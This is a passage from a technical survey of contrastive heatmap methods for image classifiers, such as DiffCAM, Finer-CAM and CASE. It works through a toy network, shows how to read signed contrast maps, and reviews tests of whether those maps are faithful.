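where $\mu$ is the group's average, $S$ records how its channels vary, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable. The heatmap is the sum of the photograph's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in $w$.

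If the channels vary independently, each channel's weight is roughly the photograph's distance from that channel's average, divided by the channel's variance. Suppose one channel is 2 above its average with a variance of 4, and another is 1 above its average with a variance of 0.5. Their weights are 0.5 and 2, so the smaller difference gets four times the weight because it is more unusual for its channel.

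Because DiffCAM needs no gradients or class scores, it also works on networks trained without labels, which have no logits to subtract. The reference group can also come from the photograph's own class, a comparison that a contrast between two logits can't make. Li and colleagues compared badly written zeros, most of which a network had misclassified as sixes, with ordinary zeros. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots, which are plausible reasons for the mistakes.

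On chest scans, DiffCAM matched the marked areas of pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.492 against 0.467. But a map can find an abnormality without explaining the classifier. DiffCAM ignores the classifier's weights, so it will highlight an unusual channel even if that channel has the same weight for every class and can't affect the choice. The map therefore shows how the photograph differs from others in the network's features, and the classifier may have used only some of those differences.

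DiffCAM also can't mark a feature that appears in the reference images but not in the photograph, because that feature's channel is zero everywhere in the photograph.

### Telling objects apart in a detector

An object detector draws boxes around several things in a picture and labels each one. If two of them are cows, their class is the same, so there is no rival class to subtract. Xia, Zhao and Chan, in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, contrast the objects instead. They make a heatmap $H_i$ for each detected object $i$, combining the evidence for its label and for the position of its box, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The difference map is

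$$\Delta_i = H_i - \max_{n \neq i} H_n.$$

In each cell, the map subtracts the attribution of whichever other object has the strongest attribution there. For a picture of a rider, two of the tested detectors attributed the rider's legs to the person, while a third attributed them equally to the person and the horse.

Xia and colleagues then gradually removed the most highlighted pixels. This affected the other objects' scores less with the difference maps than with the original heatmaps (area under the curve 99.0 against 96.1). The area for the target's score was nearly the same with both (60.7 against 61.3). When they instead added pixels to a blank image, the target's score recovered slightly less well with the difference maps (44.3 against 46.1).

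These maps help when objects overlap and someone wants to know which parts belong to which detection. But the values can't show how much more a region matters to one object than to another, because rescaling each heatmap before the subtraction gives a weak detection the same peak as a strong one. Subtracting rescaled class maps has the same problem.

### Concepts instead of locations

A heatmap can highlight a bird's wing without showing whether its colour or its shape mattered. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the logit difference among visual concepts. It uses non-negative matrix factorization to approximate activations from a late layer of a ResNet-50 as sums of ten recurring patterns per class. Each pattern is a concept, which a person can interpret by looking at the image crops where it is strongest.

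For a photograph in which concept $i$ has strength $u_i$, its score is

$$I_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (s_t - s_r)}{\partial u_i}(\alpha u)\, d\alpha.$$

This technique, called integrated gradients, increases all the concepts from zero to their actual strengths, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each concept's average gradient by its strength $u_i$. If only a linear layer follows, the gradient is constant, and the score is $u_i$ times the effect of one unit of the concept on the logit difference. The calculation then adds the same kind of terms as a contrast map but groups them by concept instead of by cell. The scores sum to the logit difference, apart from the biases and the part that the ten concepts don't reproduce.

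If we treat the toy network's channels as concepts, the scores for P against Q are these:

| Concept | Added to P's logit | Added to Q's logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The body contributes the most to P's logit but doesn't affect the choice. Visser and colleagues found a similar pattern for beagles and English foxhounds, which their network often confuses. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled, and one concept drawn from beagle pictures favored the foxhound. More of the concepts clearly favored the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

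They also removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes, which changed the logit difference more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary, single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favor the rival. They caution against relying on the exact size of the scores because the factorization loses information. For beagles and foxhounds, removing the top concepts also changed the network's evidence for dogs in general, so those concepts were not fully specific to the pair.

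Concept scores work well for summarizing many photographs. We can average the score for a wing pattern across a thousand photographs of birds, but averaging the heatmaps would blur the pattern because the wings are in different places. A single photograph may need both a heatmap and concept scores, because the scores don't show where a concept appears.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer already produces something like a heatmap, since its attention weights show how strongly the class token, the network's summary of the picture, draws on each patch. But these weights are the same for every class. Eshghi and colleagues also warn that a patch can receive a lot of attention without being important for the final class.

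Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, bring in the class through a gradient. Each patch enters the last attention layer as a list of numbers, its token. Writing $T_{ij}$ for the $j$th number in the token of patch $i$, the patch's value for class $c$ is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

This is the HiResCAM formula with patches in place of cells. Brocki and colleagues explain one class at a time, but as with HiResCAM, subtracting one class map from another gives the map of the logit difference. Their main experiments use patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 28 by 28 grid.

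When Grad-CAM is applied to a transformer, the result depends on which layer the tokens come from. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes the usual version as using the patch tokens from the final block. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens that leave this block don't affect any logit, so their gradients are zero. The patch tokens that enter the final attention layer can still affect the logits through the class token, so they can have nonzero gradients.

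Brocki and colleagues tested how much their maps depend on the class, using photographs that each contained several objects. They blurred pixels in the order given by the map for one object, then in the order given by the map for another. They measured how much worse the second map predicted the first object's score. The difference was 739 for their method, 681 for Grad-CAM and 0 for attention maps. But they had removed pairs of labels that describe the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop", so the test shows little about similar classes.

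The values don't add up to the logit difference, because the last block isn't linear. A variant uses integrated gradients, so its values add up to the change in the logit as the tokens are scaled from zero to their actual values. Part of that change can belong to the class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. Both versions explain only the last block and the classifier.

Relevance propagation can also trace the signal through the earlier blocks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* describes AttnLRP, which splits the relevance at each attention layer between the attention weights and the values they multiply. Starting the propagation with +1 for the target and −1 for the rival would give a pairwise contrast, but the method needs special rules for every kind of layer.

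### Contrast maps and counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would make the network choose the rival, whereas a contrast map divides the target's existing lead among locations. For example, Prabhushankar and colleagues describe a method by Goyal and others (2019) that uses a second image to alter a photograph until the prediction changes from P to Q.

We can do something similar in the toy network by replacing P's bottom left cell with one from a photograph of Q that shows the same body without the wing. The logits change from 7 and 6 to 6 and 7, so the network now chooses Q. The contrast map of P against Q also singles out this cell. But more than doubling the background's activation would change the prediction too, so a counterfactual is usually one of several answers.

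A contrast map can exist even when there is no counterfactual. P's weights are at least as large as R's for all three channels, and the activations can't be negative, so no photograph could give R a higher logit than P and make the network choose R. The map of P minus R still divides P's 7-point lead among the cells, with 5 points in the wing cell.

Both kinds of explanation can use concepts. Visser and colleagues divide the existing logit difference among concepts. CoCoX, an earlier method they describe, looks for the smallest set of concepts to add or remove that would change the prediction.

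Not everyone uses the terms this way. Li and colleagues call a DiffCAM map against one particular class a counterfactual explanation, reasoning that it marks what would have to change. But DiffCAM doesn't alter the photograph or check whether the prediction would flip.

A counterfactual is better for showing what change would be enough to alter the result. It takes more work because the program has to search for that change. Xia and colleagues note that exhaustive searches are often too slow and that realistic altered images are hard to generate. A contrast map needs only the original photograph and at most a couple of backward passes.

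### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it contrasts | What it needs | Output resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting class maps | Target and rival logits | Gradients or last-layer weights | Cells of the chosen layer, often 7 by 7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Target and a copy with reversed weights | A special backward pass | Cells of any convolutional layer |
| Contrastive LRP | Target and all other classes equally, or a copy with reversed weights | A special backward pass | Pixels |
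| Softmax-gradient LRP | Target and other classes by probability | A special backward pass | Pixels |
| Prabhushankar and colleagues | The network's prediction and a chosen class or number | Gradients of a loss | Cells of the last convolutional layer |
| CASE | Target and the classes most often confused with it | Gradients and labelled validation images | Cells of the last convolutional layer |
| DiffCAM | A photograph and a group of others | Reference images, no gradients | Cells of the last convolutional layer |
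| Detector difference maps | One detected object and the others | A heatmap for each object | Same as the original heatmaps |
| Contrastive Concept Importance | Target and rival logits | Gradients and learned concepts | One score per concept, no locations |
| Subtracting class-discriminative attention maps | Target and rival logits | Gradients | Patches, for example 28 by 28 |
| Counterfactual of the kind Goyal and others use | A photograph and an altered version | A second image and a search | An altered image |

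## Reading the map: what separates the predicted class from its rivals

Each cell of a contrast map has a signed value. If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, that value is how much the cell raises or lowers the target class's score relative to the rival's.

### Sign and size

Positive cells favor the target over this rival, and negative cells favor the rival. The size of a cell's value is easiest to understand as a change in the odds. Because $p_t/p_r = e^{s_t-s_r}$, a cell with value $v$ multiplies the odds of the target against the rival by $e^v$. In the map of P against Q, the wing cell has a value of 2, so it multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The background cell has a value of −1, so it multiplies them by about 0.37. Together they give odds of about 2.7, the ratio of P's 73 per cent to Q's 27.

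The effect of extra points on the probability depends on the rest of the map. In a choice between two classes, 2 extra points raise the target's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but from 99 to only 99.9 per cent.

Oh and Noh give two conditions for reading a class map. The size of a channel's weight has to show how much the channel matters to the class, and the sign has to show whether it counts for or against the class. A softmax classifier guarantees neither. Subtracting the rival's map makes the sign meaningful, but only relative to the rival. A cell with −2 in the target's map and −5 in the rival's has a contrast value of 3, although it lowers the target's logit, because it counts more strongly against the rival.

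A value near zero means that the cell favors neither class. The cell may contain nothing the network responds to, like the sky behind the spoonbill. It may contain a feature that both classes share. P's body has a value of zero against Q, but it supplies 6 of the 7 points in P's logit, and a network that also had a class for cars would probably need the body to recognize either bird. Or the cell may contain features whose contributions cancel. If a cell had a wing activation of 2 and a background activation of 4, its value against Q would be (2 × 2 − 1 × 4) / 4 = 0. Splitting the value by channel would show the two opposing contributions.

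As in DiffCAM, missing features don't show up either. If Q normally has a red crest, no cell in the map indicates that the bird in the photograph lacks one.

### What rectification and rescaling hide

Suppose the maps of P against Q for two photographs are 0, 0, 2, −1 and 0, 0, 2, −5. Leaving biases aside, P leads by 1 point in the first photograph and Q leads by 3 in the second. After rectification both maps are 0, 0, 2, 0, so the reader can't tell from them which class scored higher.

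Oh and Noh rectify even earlier when they make maps from their sigmoid copy, setting negative channel weights to zero before adding up the channels. If we did this to the weight differences between P and Q, the cell in which the wing and the background cancel would rise from 0 to 1. The map would show support for P there, even though the cell favors neither bird.

Rescaling hides the size. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, note that users nearly always see a Grad-CAM map after someone has enlarged and normalized it. If we divide each of P's two contrast maps by its own largest value, we get these numbers:

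| Cell | P minus Q | P minus R | P minus Q, rescaled | P minus R, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (body) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Top right (body) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left (body and wing) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The wing cell now has the same brightness in both maps, although it multiplies the odds by 7.4 against Q and by about 148 against R. Full brightness in a rescaled map only marks the largest value in that map, even if that value is 0.01.

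### Traits that separate similar species

In real photographs, Finer-CAM highlighted the Blue Grosbeak's wing, and different parts of the yellow bird for different rivals. Zhang and colleagues report similar results for fish, with high values at the eye and the lip. Finer-CAM also highlighted the same traits in several photographs of one species in different poses, which suggests the maps follow a part of the animal rather than a position in the picture. These are selected examples. When a target has no close lookalike, Finer-CAM may give much the same map as Grad-CAM.

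In an image of a bird on a beach, Grad-CAM highlighted part of the beach and Finer-CAM did not. Zhang and colleagues explain that the background fades when the rival classes occur in similar surroundings. The beach may still have raised the scores of all the shore birds equally, so the missing highlight doesn't show that the network ignored it. A map comparing the bird with an inland species could highlight the beach.

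### Checking traits against text

In the CLIP map that compares "red epaulets" with "bird", positive cells match "red epaulets" better, after allowing for the comparison strength. Zhang and colleagues also located a beak, a tail, a wing and a bird's head by comparing each with "bird", and a headlight by comparing it with "car". Grad-CAM often highlighted the wrong region when given only the part's name. GEM, another method for locating objects from text, tended to highlight the whole object.

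Zhang and colleagues use these text maps to check whether a classifier relies on the right traits. The CUB-200 collection of bird photographs has numerical trait labels for each of its 200 species. For a target species and its most similar rival, they subtract one set of labels from the other and keep the three traits with the largest difference. For the same photograph, they then use the trained classifier to map the contrast between the two species, and CLIP to map the contrast between each trait's name and "bird". If the maps highlight the same areas, they conclude that the classifier uses a real difference between the species.

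In the first of two examples, the classifier's map mainly matched one of the three traits, the crest. In the second, the distinguishing trait was the blue colour around the head, and the map highlighted that area too.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues compared the maps by eye. Their classifier is a single layer trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, so both kinds of map come from that encoder. If it placed information about the crest in the wrong patches, both maps could be wrong in the same way. A highlight on the head could also mean that the classifier used the crest, the head's colour or the beak. The classifier was right for only 58.4 per cent of the CUB-200 test photographs, so two successes are little evidence of how it usually chooses a class.

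Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the maps disagree, either the classifier has learned the wrong thing or the labels omit a trait. CLIP may also have failed to locate the named trait.

### How much of the evidence lies outside the object

Finer-CAM's examples mostly concern parts of an animal. Setpal and Liu instead measure how much of a contrast map lies in the context. They take the target's contrast with the average of all the classes, written $\bar C_t$, and a mask $H$ that is 1 in the cells covering the object and 0 elsewhere. The context contribution ratio is the share of the map's absolute value that lies outside the object:

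$$R = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (1-H_{ij})\,|\bar C_t(i,j)|}{\sum_{i,j} |\bar C_t(i,j)|}.$$

They calculated it for ResNet-50 networks with ordinary cross-entropy training:

| Test images | Content | Ratio, 7 by 7 map | Ratio, 14 by 14 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | Waterbirds and landbirds, some in the other group's habitat | 46.1% | 58.8% |
| Spawrious (hardest version) | AI-generated dogs of four breeds in unfamiliar settings | 44.8% | 47.3% |
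| ImageNet-BG | ImageNet objects on replaced backgrounds | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Hard-ImageNet | 15 ImageNet classes with strong contextual clues | 68.5% | 66.5% |

In individual photographs, Setpal and Liu attribute 61.4 per cent of the prediction "baseball player" to the playing field and 55.4 per cent of the prediction "bee" to the flower. Their training method, which a later section describes, lowers the average ratio on all four collections.

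The ratio doesn't measure how much of the target's lead comes from the context, because it uses absolute values, which count evidence against the target as much as evidence for it. Two context cells with values of 3 and −3 add nothing to the lead, but they add 6 to both the top and bottom of the fraction. If the 61.4 per cent is such a ratio, it doesn't mean that removing the field would reduce the player's probability by 61.4 per cent.

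The context ratio also depends on the choice of rival. P's map against the average class is 1/3, 1/3, 7/3, −1/3, so its context ratio is 10 per cent. The map of P against Q gives 33 per cent, because the body disappears while the background remains. An average over 1,000 classes may likewise understate the role of context in a close decision between two of them.

The ratio also depends on the size of the object, and a high ratio is partly a sign of small objects. In Hard-ImageNet, objects cover only 13.96 per cent of the image on average, so a map with equal values everywhere would have a ratio of about 86 per cent. The measured ratio is lower, at 68.5 per cent. The object gets the remaining 31.5 per cent, which is almost three times as much as the context gets for the same area.

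Still, classifiers do rely on context. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.8 per cent of the Hard-ImageNet photographs correctly, and 79.4 per cent when a grey box covered the object. Random guessing among the 15 classes would get about 7 per cent. The context alone was usually enough to identify the class, but these results don't show how much the network relied on it when the object was visible.

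### How precisely a cell marks a place

In a 7 by 7 map of a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the network computes the cell from a much larger area, called its receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter on this grid also takes input from the neighbouring cells, which extends its reach by 32 pixels on every side, and a deep network stacks many such filters. Together, the layers of torchvision's ResNet-50 produce a receptive field 427 pixels wide, so even a corner cell can respond to almost any part of the photograph.

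An experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows the size of the effect. They trained a network based on VGG-16, whose last feature maps had 14 rows, and permanently set the weights for the lowest 9 rows to zero, so the classifier could use only the top 5. When they traced the connections back, only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, had no effect on the prediction, even though the zeroed rows made up 64 per cent of the feature maps. The rest of the image still reached the classifier through the top 5 rows.

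Grad-CAM still highlighted places in the hidden 24 per cent because it averages the gradients. HiResCAM, the exception among the six methods described, correctly records what an upper cell contributes, but can't show how much of that contribution came from pixels further down.

A cell outside the bird can therefore contain information about the bird, and a cell on the bird can contain information about the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on how much this matters in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*. They trained networks to recognize 200 bird species and tested them on the same species pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds. For some networks, they removed the background from the photograph. For others, they removed the background cells after the last convolutional stage or transformer block. In the "frozen" networks,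 they trained only the final classifier.

| Network | No removal | Background cells removed | Background pixels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, class and patch tokens, frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B, patch tokens only, frozen | 24.7% | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B, patch tokens only, fine-tuned | 67.7% | 84.5% | 89.2% |

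If the bird's cells contained information only about the bird, removing the background cells should work about as well as removing the background pixels. In the frozen ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, removing the cells gave 12 of the 14 points of improvement gained by removing the pixels. In the fine-tuned version, it gave only 2 of 11. Fine-tuning may have led the network to carry useful background information into the bird's cells. The comparison doesn't measure this directly, because each result comes from a separately trained classifier.

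Setpal and Liu also fine-tuned most of their networks, so the same problem could affect the context contribution ratio. The ratio would miss background information in the object's cells and count object information in neighbouring cells as context. These errors shift the ratio in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the ratio which is larger.

Cells in earlier layers correspond more closely to their places in the photograph. When Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller ConvNeXt, its accuracy was 77.2 per cent with the background cells removed after the last stage, 81.2 per cent with them removed one stage earlier, and 88.0 per cent with the background pixels removed instead. A contrast map from an earlier layer may therefore locate the evidence better, but its cells no longer have to add up to the logit difference.

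### What transformers can and can't support

Setpal and Liu's doubts about transformers are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' use of them, because their methods depend on different properties of a cell. Zhang and colleagues use OpenCLIP's ViT-B-16, a CLIP model trained on the LAION-400M dataset, and repeat their tests with DINOv2, another vision transformer.

Zhang and colleagues claim that masking the highlighted pixels lowers the target's score more than the rival's. Masking tests can check that claim directly, even if the map's cells don't add up to a meaningful total and each one draws on the whole photograph. Setpal and Liu's theorems, however, require cells that add up to the logit difference, and their training method, which penalizes evidence in context cells, requires each cell to represent the place it covers.

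A transformer satisfies the first requirement if its classifier averages the last patch tokens and applies one linear layer, because the patch values then add up to the logit, as the cells of an average-pooled ResNet do. The patch values don't add up to the logit if the classifier uses the class token.

Experiments can test whether the patches represent places in the image. In Aniraj and colleagues' frozen ViT with both class and patch tokens, removing the background patches made no difference, but the class token summarizes the whole picture, so it could still pass on the background. With patch tokens only, removing the background patches raised accuracy from 24.7 to 71.6 per cent. After fine-tuning, removing them raised accuracy by 17 points, compared with 21 for removing the background pixels. That is a much larger share than in the fine-tuned ConvNeXt, so these patches seem to have kept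 much of their local information. This result comes from one transformer and one bird dataset, but it suggests that the choice of classifier matters as well as the attention layers.

### Reading one mistake

Suppose the toy network gets a new photograph of a P with the same body and wing, but a background activation of 12 instead of 4. The logits are now 7 for P, 8 for Q and 0 for R, so the network wrongly predicts Q with a probability of 73 per cent. To find out why, we map the wrong class against the true one:

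| Cell | Q map | P map | Q minus P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (body) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right (body) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left (body and wing) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The contrast map shows that the network prefers Q, the wrong class, to P, the correct one, because of the background. The background cell favors Q by 3 points, which outweighs the 2 points by which the wing cell favors P. Q's class map also includes the body, but the bird's shape does not explain why the network prefers Q to P.

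The wing cell's value of −2 shows that the wing counted towards P but that something else outweighed it. If the value were zero, the network might have failed to detect the wing or to learn that it separates the two species. A rectified map would show zero in both cases.

The background cell's contribution was decisive in this calculation. If we set it to zero and change nothing else, P leads by 2 points and gets a probability of 88 per cent. We can't yet conclude that the background pixels caused the mistake, because the cell may also contain information from the bird. We also can't predict what a different background would do, since it would produce its own activations. And one photograph doesn't show that the network usually confuses P with Q for this reason.

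Setpal and Liu describe a real mistake of this kind, in which a ResNet-50 confidently labelled a waterbird on land as a "landbird". There were only two classes, so the true class was the only rival. The heatmap showed large contributions from the land. During training, every waterbird had appeared by the water and every landbird on land. Networks trained this way were right for 98.7 per cent of test photographs with the usual habitats, but for only 41.7 per cent when the habitats were swapped, which is worse than guessing. The swap changes the background while the birds still belong to the same two groups, so the fall in accuracy supports the explanation that the land caused the mistake. The heatmap alone could show only that the evidence for "landbird" was in the cells around the bird.

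## Testing whether a contrast map is right

A contrast map can look convincing and still be wrong. Some tests take only a line of code and mainly catch programming errors. Others change the photograph, build a known answer into the network, or ask people to use the map. These take more work, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Checking the sum and swapping the classes

The cheapest test is the sum check described earlier, which can't detect evidence in the wrong place.

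Another quick test is to swap the target and the rival. Without rectification, the swap must negate every value in the map, so the map of P against Q, (0, 0, 2, −1), must become (0, 0, −2, 1).

A comparison strength other than 1 breaks this symmetry. Adding the two maps should give zero, but it gives

$$(M_t - \gamma M_r) + (M_r - \gamma M_t) = (1-\gamma)(M_t + M_r).$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, the map of P against Q is 0.8, 0.8, 2.4, −0.6, and the map of Q against P is 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, 1. The two body cells are positive in both maps, so the body seems to favor each bird over the other. The score-based version of Finer-CAM can fail even with $\gamma = 1$, because its two weights for a channel add up to $-(s_t(x_0) + s_r(x_0))$, which is zero only if the two logits for the blank image cancel.

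The swap test misses some errors that the sum check catches. If we rectify the class maps of P and R before subtracting them, the result still changes sign when we swap the classes, but its sum is 5 instead of 7.

Maps that weight the rivals by probability need a different check, because a third class can affect both maps. The probabilities of all the classes add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The unrectified maps of all the class probabilities must therefore add up to zero in every cell, unless they were rescaled separately.

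A map can pass all these tests and still be misleading. For instance, if both class maps are shifted by one cell, their difference is in the wrong place but still has the right sum and changes sign when the classes are swapped.

### Does the map change with the class?

Williamson and colleagues, who developed CASE, test whether a heatmap method gives different answers for different classes. For each photograph, they make one map for the most probable class and one for the runner-up. They take the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map and calculate what share of those pixels the two maps have in common.

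They then apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the overlaps. The test subtracts 50 per cent from each overlap, ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. The method passes if the p-value is below 0.05, which means that such low overlaps would be unlikely if the median were 50 per cent or more.

For each network, Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation images and kept the ones that the network classified correctly. These are the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet:

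| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks, as did Ablation-CAM, which weights each channel by how much the score falls when that channel is removed. Only Score-CAM and CASE passed on the ResNet-50, and only CASE passed on all four networks.

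The p-values don't show how much the maps overlapped. Two random selections of 5 per cent of the pixels would share about 5 per cent of those pixels, so with hundreds of photographs a method could easily pass with a typical overlap of 40 per cent.

The DenseNet results depend on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues used the network's last convolution, where on average fewer than 20 channels were active for a class. They suggest that DenseNet learns a few highly selective features. A simpler explanation is that this convolution has only 32 channels. A DenseNet-201 joins them to 1,888 others from earlier layers before it classifies the image, so the map leaves out most of the evidence. When Williamson and colleagues used the final normalization layer, which includes all 1,920 channels, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. They also retrained the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds,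 and every method passed each time. This result was therefore not due to a lucky training run, though the choice of layer could still explain it.

A class map can fail this test and still be accurate. If a classifier's scores for two similar birds both come mostly from the body, accurate class maps for them should overlap. The failures are better evidence that single-class maps are unsuited to explaining why a classifier prefers one class over another than that they are inaccurate.

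Passing is also weak evidence that a plain contrast map is right. The highest values in the map of P against Q are the lowest in the map of Q against P, so the brightest 5 per cent can't overlap, apart from ties, even if both class maps are wrong. CASE also removes what the target shares with similar classes, which tends to reduce the overlap, although its map doesn't reverse exactly when the classes are swapped.

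### Masking the highlighted pixels

Masking tests check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with those the map highlights most, and plots the target class's probability as they are removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so a lower score is better.

Deletion ignores the rival. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced the relative confidence drop for Finer-CAM. If $p_t$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the target and the most similar class before masking, and $p_t^*$ and $p_r^*$ are the probabilities afterwards, it is

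$$RD = (p_t - p_t^*) - (p_r - p_r^*).$$

The relative drop is the amount by which the target's lead over the rival shrinks. If the target falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while the rival rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so the relative drop is 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues got these results with Grad-CAM and with Finer-CAM built on it:

| Photographs | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop, 5% masked | Relative drop, 10% masked |
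|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Birds-525 | Finer-CAM | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.260 |
| CUB-200 | Grad-CAM | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| CUB-200 | Finer-CAM | 0.024 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
| Cars | Grad-CAM | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Cars | Finer-CAM | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.071 |

Finer-CAM's gains over Grad-CAM are small. On Birds-525, masking 5 per cent of the pixels reduced the target's lead by 17.4 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 19.2 with Finer-CAM, an improvement of 1.8 points, or about a tenth. The deletion score improved by 0.003, or about 4 per cent.

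But the gains in relative drop are consistent. Zhang and colleagues made the comparison for every combination of three heatmap methods, five photograph collections and two image encoders. With 5 per cent masked, the relative drop increased in 29 of the 30 cases. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with the DINOv2 encoder, where it fell from 0.042 to 0.036. The researchers report no margins of error, and the 30 cases are not independent because they share photographs and encoders. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

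The deletion results differ from this pattern. With DINOv2, deletion got slightly worse in 11 of the 15 cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that the whole deletion curve is a poor test of a map that highlights small details, and that it ignores similar classes. Both points are fair, but discounting deletion leaves the relative drop as the main masking evidence for Finer-CAM.

CASE gave a similar result. Williamson and colleagues masked each map's brightest pixels and measured only the fall in the target's probability. On the ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the VGG-19, CASE's average fall of 0.132 was significantly smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. They write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE there, but in their table Grad-CAM++ has the smallest fall, 0.102. They suggest that features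 specific to one class may affect the target's probability less than strong features that several classes share.

Xie and colleagues designed another contrastive measure for their confusion clusters. They multiply the target's probability by one minus the total probability of its rivals, and record how far this product falls when they remove every pixel where the map is at least half its peak value. They then divide the fall by a factor that grows with the size of the highlighted area once it exceeds 5 per cent of the image. This penalizes a map that includes the crucial pixels only because it highlights nearly everything. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 scored 0.082 with clusters, 0.070 when they subtracted all the other top classes at once, and 0.068 with separate maps. For their photograph of a cello, the separate map had 12,402 pixels above half its peak value and the cluster map had 2,377.

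### Why the masking results are hard to interpret

The relative drop favors a map computed against the runner-up class, because that map directly optimizes what the metric measures. Finer-CAM's default map, which averages over three similar classes, has the same advantage to a lesser degree.

The result was still not guaranteed, because the map comes from a calculation on the network's late layers, while the test changes pixels. If the cells had little to do with the pixels beneath them, masking those pixels would not have reduced the lead by more. The test therefore gives some evidence that the map marks the right places, but it can't show that a contrast is the best explanation.

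Another problem is that masked photographs look unlike anything in the training data. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, list this among their objections to masking tests. A network may lose confidence because the photograph has a grey hole in it, whatever the hole covers. Retraining the network on masked photographs would make them familiar, but the test would then assess a different network. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. If a heatmap closely follows a bird's outline, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the bird.

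An independent test would need a score that doesn't simply measure the difference the method was built to find, and it would have to keep the photograph realistic and the network unchanged. For example, one could replace the highlighted wing with the wing of a similar bird in the same pose, then do the same with an equally large part of the body. If the map is right, replacing the wing should change the network's choice more often than replacing the body part. The experimenter should choose the rival class before seeing the map and include random regions of the same size for comparison.

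### Wang and Wang's experiments

Wang and Wang's test with very small pixel changes, described earlier, avoids large holes. If $\phi$ is the explanation, $x^0$ the original photograph and $N$ the number of steps, each step is

$$x^{n+1} = x^n + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\text{sign}\big(\phi(x^n)\big),$$

and no pixel may move more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. They used 1, 2 and 10 steps. The weighted contrast did best, but tiny changes along a gradient are also a standard way to fool a network, so the result doesn't show that the pixels form features a person would recognize.

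They ran their blurring test not only on birds but also on photographs of aircraft, food, flowers and cars. This table gives the runner-up's average share of the top two classes' probability after they blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive, or as negative, for the runner-up:

| Photographs | Original | Positive regions kept, Grad-CAM | Positive regions kept, weighted contrast | Negative regions kept, Grad-CAM | Negative regions kept, weighted contrast |
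|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

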